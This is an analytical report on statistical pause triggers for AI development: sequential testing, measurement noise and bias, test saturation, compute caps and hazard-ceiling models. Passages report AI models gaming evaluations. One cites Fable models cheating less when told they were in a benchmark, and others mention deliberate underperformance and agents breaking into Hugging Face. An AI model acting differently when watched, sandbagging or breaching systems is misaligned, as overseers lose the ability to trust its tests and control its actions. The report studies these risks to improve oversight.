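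Clean results can be even weaker evidence when the test looks for rare behavior. Kaur compares a model that does harm on one prompt in 1,000 with a model that does so on one in 2,000. If a benchmark of 520 prompts produces no harmful answers, the odds that the model is the more harmful one are multiplied by only 0.77. In the example above, that lowers the chance of danger from 10 percent to about 8. If the rates are one in 100 and one in 200, the same result cuts the odds by a factor of nearly 14. The strength of a clean result therefore depends on how differently dangerous and safe models would behave on the prompts, not just on the number of prompts.

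The losses from false alarms and missed thresholds are hard to estimate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) places three quarters of the full-speed scenario's cumulative danger in the upper half of the capability scale. This implies that a lab that reaches F = 0.5 safely and continues at full speed has about a 65 percent chance of catastrophe over the next three months. But C_fn should include only the part of that risk that a pause would remove, which depends on what the lab does during the pause.

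For misuse, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues for basing thresholds on expected harm, which would supply a C_fn. It adds that expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, a key input for biological risks, are still missing. A needless pause can also do harm beyond the lost months. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) warns that overly strict tests can make people lose trust in them and ignore a later, real alarm. A simulation could include this by making the developer less likely to obey later alarms after each false one.

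### Testing until the answer is clear

The cost formula treats the decision as final, but an unsure developer can test again. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, gives a rule for when to stop testing. After each result, the tester calculates how much more likely that result is if the model is dangerous than if it is safe. The tester multiplies these ratios together, or adds their logarithms, and stops when the total is high enough to judge the model dangerous or low enough to judge it safe.

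If F = 0.6 is dangerous and F = 0.4 is safe, with σ = 0.1 and no bias, each score M adds 20 × (M − 0.5) to the running total. A score of 0.56 adds 1.2, and a score of 0.44 subtracts 1.2. If the developer pauses at a total of 2.6 and clears the model at −2.6, both error rates are about 2.3 percent. Averaging a fixed set of four tests gives the same error rates, but the sequential version needs only about two on average.

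Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) prove in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests* that, for an idealized continuous signal, Wald's method reduces the average sample size by 36 to 75 percent when the two error rates are equal. The reduction grows as the tester demands more accuracy.

A coin-tossing example in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) also shows where the method performs poorly. A conventional test for a biased coin takes 280 tosses. The sequential test needs about 138 on average if the coin is fair, and 139 if it has the bias the test was designed to find. If the bias is smaller, the average rises to 235 tosses, and the test detects the bias only 48 percent of the time. A smaller bias corresponds to an AI model close to the threshold, where a developer most needs an answer.

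Retesting can also tempt a developer to keep testing until it gets the result it wants, or an outside auditor to keep going until something looks alarming. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) addresses the auditor's side by treating the test as a series of bets. The auditor starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the model is safe, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the model is safe, the auditor's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5 percent, however many tests there are and whenever the auditor stops. By comparison, ten separate tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, have a 40 percent chance of producing at least one. The guarantee doesn't limit false negatives, and it fails if there is a bias shared across the tests, because the odds are then no longer fair.

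### When capability keeps rising

Wald's method suits a single model under review, whose capability stays the same between tests. When tests are monthly, capability changes between them, and the problem becomes what statisticians call quickest change detection. The goal is to detect a shift in a series of noisy measurements soon after it happens, without knowing in advance when it will happen and without raising too many false alarms.

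The rule "pause if M ≥ θ" is the oldest method in this field, the Shewhart chart from factory quality control. It uses only the latest measurement, which, as the review *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) points out, loses the information in earlier ones. The CuSum (cumulative sum) method keeps that information. In the running example, it adds 20 × (M − 0.5) to a total after each test, as Wald's method does, but resets the total to zero whenever it goes negative, so months of safe scores can't offset a later rise. Scores of 0.55, 0.58 and 0.57 would never set off a single-test trigger at 0.6, but together they bring the CuSum total to 4.

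A third method, due to Albert Shiryaev, is similar to the cost formula. The observer updates the probability that the shift has happened and stops when that probability passes a set level. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection* that this method gives the shortest average delay for any chosen limit on false alarms if the observer knows what the measurements look like before and after the shift, and the shift is equally likely at every step.

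Their simulations show how much patience the method needs. The measurements shift by one standard deviation, with a 1 percent chance of the shift at each step:

| Probability of a false alarm | Average delay, in measurements |
|---|---|
| 12% | 6.9 |
| 5.9% | 8.9 |
| 0.56% | 13.9 |
| 0.056% | 18.6 |

Each tenfold cut in false alarms requires about five more measurements. That is fine for a factory that measures something every minute, but with monthly tests even the top row means a seven-month delay. In the 18-month scenario, capability goes from 0.5 to 1 in three months.

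In a takeoff, capability keeps rising after it passes the threshold, so each test is easier to read than the last. Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, work out how much this reduces the detection delay. Let α be the false alarm rate per measurement. With a one-time shift, the delay grows in proportion to |log α|, so going from one false alarm in 100 measurements to one in 10,000 doubles it. If the signal grows exponentially, the delay grows only with the logarithm of |log α|. For a signal that doubles between measurements, the same reduction in false alarms adds half a measurement to the delay. These results are limits for very low false alarm rates, so they are only rough guides for a handful of tests.

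The developer doesn't need to know the growth rate to use this method. One version tries a range of growth rates as well as possible starting dates, and in the limit it does as well as it would if the rate were known. The observer has to keep a window of past results and search it again after each new one, which takes more computing than ordinary CuSum but isn't an obstacle in a simulation.

Applying these results to a takeoff raises two problems. First, the theory assumes that measurements are steady before the change, whereas a developer's scores rise from the start, with no distinct change at F = 0.5. *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (2021) is closer to this case because it tests only whether the average has passed a preset level and assumes nothing else about the average's later path, but it also assumes a steady beginning. Second, the theory counts delay in measurements,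 while the danger depends on capability. With σ = 0.1, one test has a 98 percent chance of starting a pause only when F is 0.2 past the trigger. A faster-growing model reaches that point sooner but is just as dangerous when it does.

A takeoff simulation can use Shiryaev's idea without assuming a steady beginning. The simulated developer holds a few thousand candidate paths for F, some fast and some slow, each with its own bias. After every test, it gives more weight to the paths that fit the scores so far. It pauses when the combined weight of the paths that will pass the threshold before it could next stop research exceeds C_fp/(C_fp + C_fn). This rule accounts for all past scores, the growth buffer and how bad each kind of error is. Its weakness is that at least one candidate has to be close to the true path. If none of them accelerates as fast as the real takeoff, the pause will come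 late.

### Noise, willingness and obedience

A "probabilistic" trigger could mean that the test is noisy, that the chance of pausing rises smoothly with capability, or that the developer might not follow its own rule. All three can produce the same probability of a pause on a single test, but they differ over a whole run because the simulation makes random draws at different times for each.

To model noise in the test, the simulation must draw new random noise at each test and draw the bias once per run. This version suits questions about testing, such as how often to test or where to set the trigger. It is also the only version that lets a modeler estimate the value of a better test.

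The modeler can also leave out the test and use a smooth curve that gives the probability of a pause at each value of F. For example, a pause might have a 16 percent chance of starting in a month when F is 0.4, and an 84 percent chance when F is 0.6. This works well when the decision follows no written rule, such as when a government becomes more willing to step in as AI becomes more capable. The probability must apply to a stated period of time. If the modeler uses the monthly 16 percent at every weekly step, the chance of a pause within a month becomes 53 percent. If the curve represents doubt about where the government would draw the line, the modeler should sample that threshold once per run, which is mathematically the same as a shared bias.

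The modeler should also draw the developer's compliance only once per run, because a company that ignores one alarm will probably ignore the next. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the developer won't comply. With one draw per run, 20 percent of runs have no pause, however good the tests are. If the modeler draws again at each test, the chance that the developer ignores three alarms in a row is only 0.8 percent, so nearly every run with three alarms has a pause.

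Nobody has a good estimate of the probability that a developer would follow its own pause policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy on halting development a score of 25 percent, partly because the policy named no explicit threshold for a pause. The score rates the policy's text, not the odds that the company would follow it, but a vague rule is easier to break without admitting it. Noisy tests also make evasion easier. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, list motivated reasoning among the barriers to effective testing. They warn that people under a tight deadline dismiss early warnings as false positives and work to justify the dismissal. Gekker and colleagues recommend that experts settle what counts as crossing a threshold while they design the test, since disputes do far more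 damage after the results are in. Test noise and disobedience may therefore not be independent in a model, because a developer is more likely to explain away a score just above the trigger than one far above it.

A deterministic trigger is still the right choice for explaining how a pause works or for checking the code. It is also a fair approximation when capability changes between tests by much more than the typical test error.

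### What a deterministic trigger hides

To add test errors to the simulation loop, a modeler can do the following:

1. At the start of each run, draw the bias b, and draw whether the developer will obey.
2. Advance capability F as usual.
3. On each test date, draw fresh noise e and calculate the score M.
4. Apply the pause rule to M. The simulated developer never gets to use F itself.
5. Record the month and the capability at which the pause begins, or record that it never does.
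6. Repeat for several thousand runs and report the whole distribution.

The Monte Carlo method estimates probabilities by running a model many times with random inputs. Estimating rare outcomes takes many runs. If the true probability of a run ending without a pause is 2.4 percent, a batch of 1,000 runs could easily give an estimate anywhere from 1.4 to 3.4 percent. To compare two policies, the modeler should use the same random draws for both, so that luck doesn't account for the difference.

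The example is simple enough to work out exactly. It uses the 18-month scenario with monthly tests, a trigger of 0.5, and a developer who always obeys and stops on the day of the test. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, as does the bias in the last column.

| Month the pause begins | Capability F | Perfect test | Noise only | Noise and shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or earlier | 0.29 or less | 0% | 3% | 12% |
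| 13 or 14 | 0.35 or 0.41 | 0% | 23% | 24% |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0% | 35% | 22% |
| 16 | 0.60 | 100% | 33% | 25% |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0% | 6% | 15% |
| No pause before takeoff ends | 1.00 | 0% | Under 0.1% | 2% |

With a perfect test, every run pauses in month 16. Noise alone mostly makes the pause earlier, because each monthly test is another chance for a false alarm. The average capability at the pause is just over 0.5 in both noisy columns, compared with 0.60 for the perfect test, so a modeler who reported only averages might conclude that test errors improve safety.

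The late runs are evidence against that. With shared bias, more than one run in six reaches F = 0.75 before a pause, and most of the danger in Gan's scenario lies in the upper half of the scale. When the tests understate capability by 0.2, 26 percent of runs finish the takeoff without pausing. A 20 percent chance that the developer disobeys would raise the share of all runs with no pause from 2 percent to about 22 percent. These are the runs in which the policy fails, and a deterministic simulation leaves them all out.

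### A gap in the published models

A search of research preprints found no takeoff simulation with an explicit noisy pause trigger, although one may exist elsewhere. Gan's cap on monthly risk, for instance, uses the exact simulated risk. Gan's paper on agreements between countries includes costly monitoring to catch a rival that secretly advances during a pause, but it doesn't model errors in a capability test.

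The nearest published work is the model by Bova and colleagues, which simulates imperfect tests for a danger threshold but leaves out the feedback that drives a takeoff. A hidden level of danger rises by one unit per time step. Tests exist for each level, some more sensitive than others, and the evaluators' estimate is the highest level that any test has detected. The chance of missing a threshold y* when the true level is y is

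exp(−∫ r(u) du), taken from y* to y

where r(u) is the sensitivity of the tests at level u. Only tests between the threshold and the current level can reveal that a model has crossed it.

The simulations place the threshold at 5 on a scale of 10 and compare strong tests with tests one quarter as sensitive. If sensitivity is the same at every level, even the weak tests miss the crossing slightly less than 10 percent of the time, and when they detect it, they are 1.5 steps late on average. If evaluators run out of tests for the most dangerous abilities, so that sensitivity drops sharply above level 6, the weak tests miss the crossing 40 percent of the time and the strong ones about 10 percent. If the threshold lies in the poorly tested region, both miss it more than 80 percent of the time.

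In this model the results of old tests persist, so repeating a test gives no new information, and test errors behave more like a shared bias than like fresh noise. The model also assumes no false positives, an assumption the authors suggest relaxing in future work. Until then, it can show how a pause comes late or never, but it can't weigh that danger against the harm of needless pauses. The authors designed the model to fit inside larger models of AI development, and Gan's equation could supply the rising capability it lacks.

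## How accurately tests measure dangerous capability

So far the noise and the bias have each had a standard deviation of 0.1, a value assumed for convenience. Results from real evaluations suggest that the noise is smaller. The bias could well be larger, and it makes models look weaker than they are more often than it makes them look stronger.

Nobody has measured either error on the F scale, because F doesn't correspond to any benchmark. But many results can be expressed as months of progress. At the starting pace of Gan's 18-month scenario, a month of research adds 0.012 to F, so a test that is wrong by eight months of ordinary progress is wrong by about 0.1. This conversion is crude, since it assumes that the scale also fits progress before takeoff, but it allows very different errors to be compared in the same unit.

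### Repeated tries and changed wordings

A language model can answer a question correctly on one try and get it wrong on the next, or fail when the wording changes slightly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects in 18 models. The Google researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a photo have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

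The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 86 percent. The least consistent model scored almost 99 percent if one success was enough and 19 percent if it had to succeed every time. Small failure rates can add up to a large drop, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time gives four right answers in a row only 89 percent of the time if its failures are independent.

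Which score a developer should use depends on the danger, and repeating a test more times doesn't correct for choosing the wrong score. Someone seeking weapons advice can ask the same question many times, so one good answer may be enough, and a score that counts only consistent success understates the risk. An agent doing research on its own may need to get a hundred steps in a row right. At 97 percent per step, it would complete all hundred about 5 percent of the time, so its single-try score overstates what it can do.

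The exam probably exaggerates how erratic models are in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. The exam doesn't test dangerous skills, but one result matters for tests that do. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. In the weapons test that shows a model a photo of a half-finished laboratory procedure, a model might misread the photo even though it knows the chemistry. A user who described the scene in words would then still get the dangerous advice.

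Random sampling error is a smaller problem. On a test with 50 independent questions, a score near a 50 percent trigger has a standard deviation of 7 percentage points, and using 200 questions halves that. If the score rises from 10 to 90 percent while F rises by 0.3, 7 points correspond to about 0.03 of F, well below the 0.1 assumed earlier. Close variants of one question provide less information than independent questions, so the real error is somewhat larger.

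### Confidence intervals on time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well AI agents handle long tasks. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a human expert. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because the model could do most of the tasks, and few of them were long enough to show where it would fail.

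The ends of that interval are four doublings apart. METR estimated around that time that the horizon was doubling roughly every four months, so the interval covers about 16 months of progress. That implies a standard deviation of about four months, or 0.05 of F. The interval for GPT-5 in August 2025 was narrower, about 1 to 4.5 hours, which implies a standard deviation of 0.03 of F.

The interval reflects both luck in individual runs and the choice of tasks, and running the same tasks again removes only the luck. If METR happened to choose tasks that suit language models, every model it tests will look too capable until METR writes new tasks. Most of this error therefore belongs in the simulation's bias b rather than in its noise.

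A trigger based on pace, such as "double the earlier rate of progress," is less exposed to errors from the choice of tasks than a trigger at a fixed level. If the tasks make every model look, say, 30 percent better, the measured rate of growth from one model to the next is still right. The pace-based trigger fails once the tasks become so easy that new models can't score much higher than old ones.

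### Capability that testers fail to bring out

Evaluators see only what a model can do with the prompts, tools and time they give it. Gekker and colleagues describe a dilemma in testing whether a model can discover security flaws. If evaluators let it search the internet, it may find a published account of the flaw, and they learn nothing about its ability to discover new ones. If they cut off access, the test no longer resembles a real attack, since real attackers can use the internet. A test can also overstate a model's ability to discover flaws if the model saw the flaw during training and solves the task from memory.

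The most useful estimate of how much testers can miss is an old one, from Davidson and three colleagues' *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023). The paper reviews techniques such as better prompting, web browsing and choosing the best of several answers, and estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same gains. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in compute, and some more than a twentyfold one. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the rate Anthropic uses as an illustration, fivefold and twentyfold increases equal 9 and 16 months of progress, or about 0.1 and 0.2 of F.

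These are probably upper limits for a careful developer today, because the review covered published successes and developers now build many of the techniques into their models and tests. But somebody may still discover a new technique after testing ends, which would make the model more capable without new training.

### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish a good model from a better one. A saturated test can't rule out a dangerous capability. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automated research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, and the judgment rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's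 evidence did not adequately support that conclusion.

Asking people who use the model every day is sensible when no available test is hard enough, but the 16 colleagues' answers are not independent. They have used the same model for similar work, and their company would have to act if they said it could replace them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, says that by August the company's best task-based tests of research automation had also saturated. Anthropic still called the risk low, but with noticeably less confidence.

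A simulation can represent saturation by giving the test a ceiling c, so that the score becomes

M = min(F + b + e, c)

Suppose the ceiling is 0.3 and the trigger is 0.5. If the simulated developer has to prove danger before pausing, it goes through the whole takeoff without pausing and misses the threshold, because the score can never reach the trigger. If it instead has to rule out danger, it treats a score at the ceiling as an alarm and pauses around month 12 of the 18-month scenario. This is a false alarm, because F doesn't reach 0.5 until about three months later.

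### Models that recognize tests

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better, try harder or hold back. Only holding back hides a capability, but all three make the results a poor predictor of how the model behaves outside the test.

Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, show that models often recognize tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal states in each transcript of an automated behavior audit, and a judge then scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36, 35 and 32 percent for three earlier models.

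The 43 percent figure is a frequency, not the size of an effect, so a modeler can't use it as a bias. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. The capability score could still be right even if the model makes a different choice in 43 percent of transcripts, as long as that choice has nothing to do with the skill being tested.

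*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) does give a size for the effect, from a small experiment that tempted two Claude models to cheat. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 percent of runs. Cheating by its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, the chart covers a single environment, and peralice calls the result very tentative. The experiment also measured honesty, not ability. If a capability score fell by the same 27 points on a test like the one described earlier, the bias would be about −0.1. This estimate is a guess, but it is hard to find a better one.

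Training can cause a similar error even if the model doesn't detect the test. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training just taught the models to do well on them.

The change between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 also suggests that this bias should vary during a simulated takeoff. A modeler could let it grow with capability, for instance by setting b to −0.2 × F. The score is then four-fifths of true capability, so a trigger set at a score of 0.5 takes effect only when F reaches 0.625.

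### What an outside evaluator can establish

An outside evaluator could in principle correct some of these errors. METR reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in two parts, and both reviews show how much an outside evaluator can currently correct.

The first part concerned misalignment, meaning models that act against their developer's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if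 there were one.

That last doubt is the most serious one for a trigger. An assessment that would be equally reassuring whether the risk was low or high provides almost no information. The reviewers' other argument for low risk is that the models can't do much harm yet. That argument depends on capability tests, and it will stop working as capability rises, which in a takeoff could be within months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger hidden capabilities than the company believes, that capabilities might change suddenly with scale, and that test awareness might be more common than the company thinks.

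Jurkovic and colleagues describe this review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The review therefore shows more about Anthropic's evidence than about the models. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The second part, on automated research, used much more private information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, this was a real false negative by a developer with a written threshold and good access to its own models. Having more private information did not settle the question. METR's *Independent Assessment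 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so other experts can't check the reasoning.

Outside reviews also take time. Both reviews covered models as of July 15, but METR published them 97 and 113 days later, on October 20 and November 5. In the 18-month scenario, a review of a model at F = 0.5 would arrive after takeoff had ended. An evaluator working inside the company could be much faster. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access because testing only the finished model misses dangers that arise earlier. Its example is the July 2026 break-in at the AI platform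 Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened well before any final test.

### Ranges for a simulation

The table lists starting values based on these results. A negative bias makes the model look less capable than it is, so the pause comes late and the developer should lower its trigger. A positive bias has the opposite effect. All the conversions to F are rough, even in the rows based on measurements.

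| Source of error | Range to try | Does repetition remove it? | Effect on the pause | Measured or guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck on a test of 50 to 200 questions | σ of 0.01 to 0.03 | Yes | Early or late | Calculated from the number of questions |
| Time-horizon estimates | Standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.05, mostly in b | Only the luck in individual runs | Early or late | Measured, 2025 and 2026 |
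| Scoring one success or every success | b of −0.1 to 0.1 | No | Late for misuse if the test demands consistency | Gap measured on easy questions; b guessed |
| Weak prompting or tools | b of −0.2 to 0 | No | Late | Gains measured in 2023; today's b guessed |
| Answers memorized in training | b of 0 to 0.1 | No | Early | Guessed |
| Saturated test | Ceiling c of 0.2 to 0.5 | No | Never, or early if the developer treats the ceiling as an alarm | Saturation observed; c guessed |
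| Test recognition | b of −0.2 to 0, larger at high F | No | Late | Frequency measured; b guessed |
| Wait for an outside review | 3 to 4 months | No | Late | Measured, 2026 |

A modeler shouldn't add up the worst value in every row, because the rows can overlap. For example, poor prompting and deliberate underperformance can both leave the same skill unused.

Even moderate measurement errors can delay a pause. Suppose monthly tests have a bias of −0.15, noise of 0.05 and a trigger at 0.5, and the developer stops on the day of the test. In the 18-month scenario, only 15 percent of runs then pause by month 16, when a perfect test would have stopped them all. Another 83 percent pause in month 17, at F = 0.75, and 2 percent never pause. Noise this small rarely causes a false alarm, so the developer would see consistent, reassuring results until very late. Moving the trigger to 0.35 would cancel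 the bias exactly, but only a developer that knew the size of the bias could choose that trigger with confidence.

### Tests or compute as the trigger

Errors of this size have led people who agree that AI development needs some limit to disagree about when to impose it. Some would make a company stop when a model looks dangerous or its safeguards fall short. Others would limit compute for AI research right away, regardless of test results.

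Westover (2026) makes the case against relying on tests in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, a post on the AI Futures Project's blog that criticizes one popular proposal. Under that proposal, a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if they are not convinced. Westover argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Companies might then carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

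Westover thinks the rule would be a mistake even if a test could perfectly predict whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Thieves could still steal the methods of a company near the danger level, then build and deploy the dangerous model themselves. Rivals and foreign governments would have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later, but slowing down now would show them that it is serious. A company would also have a reason to avoid the tests most likely to stop its development.

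Westover also compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than expected. A safety buffer only partly solves this problem, because the developer may misjudge its own future speed, just as the driver may misjudge the brakes. The incentive to avoid tests seems harder to address. The developer partly controls the bias b, so a modeler can't treat b as independent of the rule.

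Amodei favors thresholds tied to safeguards and rejects a general pause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the technology has great benefits, and Amodei believes companies can build it safely. A rule tied to safeguards gives up those benefits only when the danger seems real, while a compute cap also slows harmless work. Lifland disagrees mainly about how long safety will take, and thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would require many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is far shorter than that, in Lifland's view, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

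*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the cap on research compute that the AI Futures Project now favors. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, auditors would verify the figures, and capabilities research would get no more than a set share, for example 15 percent. In Gan's equation, this means lowering x from 0.5 to 0.15, which immediately cuts research speed to 55 percent of normal. The cap doesn't depend on test scores, so a model can't weaken it by doing badly on a test.

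Measurements of compute can also be wrong. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that a company could get around almost any limit on research by doing the prohibited work on unmonitored computers. Suppose a lab hides a tenth of its compute, uses all of it for research and obeys the 15 percent cap on the rest. It then spends 23.5 percent of its total compute on research. In Gan's scenario, speed grows only with the square root of compute, so research runs 25 percent faster than it would if the lab fully complied. This weakens the cap, but a saturated test that never starts a pause would be worse.

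Besides being capped, compute can be used to decide when a pause begins. Raman and colleagues note that compute has become the common first filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny, and that both the EU AI Act and a since-rescinded US executive order used it this way. But it works badly as the trigger for a pause in Gan's model, because compute grows on a fixed schedule in that model. Pausing when the lab has 5.7 times its starting compute is the same as pausing at month 15, so it has the same drawback as any dated pause when the speed of takeoff is uncertain.

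A regulator could keep the compute trigger and use tests to recalibrate it. It would raise the limit if models at the limit were much weaker than expected, and lower it if algorithms improved faster than expected. Test errors would still affect the limit, but the regulator could combine results from many tests and several models before changing it, instead of relying on one score. In a fast takeoff, the limit would need frequent updates, so slow reviews would again be a problem.

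The AI Futures Project's preference for caps is also slight. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), writing under their usernames, compare caps with deployment lags, which keep a company's newest models out of its own research, and with freezes, which exclude models above a chosen capability level. They rate caps as "similarly good or slightly better" and would ideally combine all three. A freeze requires someone to measure capability, so this combination would still depend on tests.

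A cap on research compute supports a test better if regulators set it as a fixed amount rather than a percentage of the lab's growing total. Without a cap, a threshold at F = 0.5 needed a safety buffer of 0.25, with tests every three months and a one-month lag. Capping research at 15 percent of the lab's total compute from the start of the scenario reduces the buffer only to 0.21, because the allowed research compute grows with the total. Westover suggests limiting research to a fraction of the compute spending at the end of 2026, which is a fixed amount. If research compute stays at 15 percent of the lab's starting total, the buffer falls to 0.08, and a test every three months becomes far more useful.

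## Mathematical models of when a pause should end

In the earlier example of a pause with a separate exit, safety work raises the highest safe capability by an assumed 0.02 a month. Gan's model of risk ceilings supplies a mechanism for that increase. In Gan's account, resumption depends on how dangerous the next AI models would be. Danger rises with capability, but safety knowledge lowers the danger of every later model.

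### The hazard equation

The model measures danger as a hazard, the chance of catastrophe per month given that none has happened yet. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. At any moment,

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

- h(F) is the state hazard, which comes from operating a model of capability F. It accrues with time, because every month of use gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions.
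- k(F) × dF/dt is the step hazard, which comes from training a more capable model whose properties nobody knows yet. It accrues with progress. A lab that goes half as fast halves its monthly step hazard but takes twice as long, so the total is the same.
- S is safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to S halves both kinds of hazard.

Monthly hazards add up to a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of 0.05 a month for a year gives H = 0.6, or a 45 percent chance. A pause removes the step hazard while it lasts, but the state hazard continues. Leaving aside the effects of compute that builds up during the pause, waiting only helps if S grows. Its growth rate is

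dS/dt = a × 0.086 × y(s)

The lab chooses s, the share of its compute that goes to safety research, and y(s) is the ratio of the resulting speed of learning to the speed at the usual 5 percent share. Gan assumes that half of normal learning needs no dedicated compute, because the lab learns from studying its deployed models. The other half grows with the square root of the share. If a pause moves all capability research compute to safety, the lab learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. If the lab also moves the compute that serves customers, it learns only 2.74 times as fast as usual.

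The remaining term, a, is the productivity of safety research, and nobody has measured it. At a = 1, the value Gan fits to the scenario, a month of research at the usual share reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent.

### Where the numbers come from

The fit relies on two judgments from the AI Futures Project's worked example, which puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent at full speed and about 40 percent under a safety-case regime. Under that regime, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan represents the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, with compute held constant, and solves for the learning rate that would produce the 40 percent chance.

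This translation is loose because the AI Futures Project favors safety cases partly because they would slow development late in takeoff, when the danger is greatest, whereas Gan's version puts all the delay at the start. So a = 1 is a reference point, and there is little evidence that real safety research is that productive.

Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites Samotsvety Forecasting's estimate of 25 percent for misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers. The productivity requirements described below stay the same when the scenario is rerun with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, but only because Gan lowers the limit on monthly hazard in the same proportion.

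### A rule that slows down to stay under a ceiling

Gan's ceiling controller is the closest published example of a state-dependent rule for slowing and resuming. It keeps the monthly hazard at or below a ceiling c of 0.0492, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. The AI Futures Project gives an example cap of 1 percent per company and calls even that "enormously high", since US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

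At each time step, the controller solves the hazard equation for the fastest speed that the ceiling permits:

dF/dt = [c × e^S − h(F)] / k(F)

The first term in the brackets is the danger the lab can tolerate with its current safety knowledge. Subtracting the state hazard leaves an allowance for progress. The lab runs at full speed when the allowance is large and stops when it is zero. The controller moves any freed research compute to safety, which increases S and therefore the allowance, so development resumes without a separate exit rule.

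In the 18-month scenario, the hazard reaches the ceiling at month 13.1, when F is about 0.35. The controller then slows the lab just enough to keep the hazard there, and takeoff ends at month 30 instead of month 18. The chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 64.5 percent, because the lab spends 16.9 months at a hazard of 0.0492, which adds 0.83 to the cumulative hazard of 0.20 it had already reached. A 12-month pause that starts in month 1.5, with the freed compute going to safety, causes the same delay but leaves a risk of only 20 percent. A monthly ceiling doesn't limit how many months the lab spends at a high hazard. Gan notes that a budget for total hazard would limit the probability of catastrophe directly.

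The controller is given the exact hazard, but a real regulator would have to estimate h, k and S, which no one has measured. Estimating the hazard at half its true value has the same effect as doubling the ceiling. The AI Futures Project points out that METR's published frontier risk report contains no quantitative risk estimates, which this kind of regulation would need.

### The shortest time in which a lab could comply

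However a lab schedules its work, it needs enough safety knowledge by the end of takeoff to keep the final model under the ceiling. That gives a minimum time:

1. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Reducing it by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. With all compute in safety research and a = 1, each halving takes 2.9 months.
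4. The total, before rounding, is 17.2 months.

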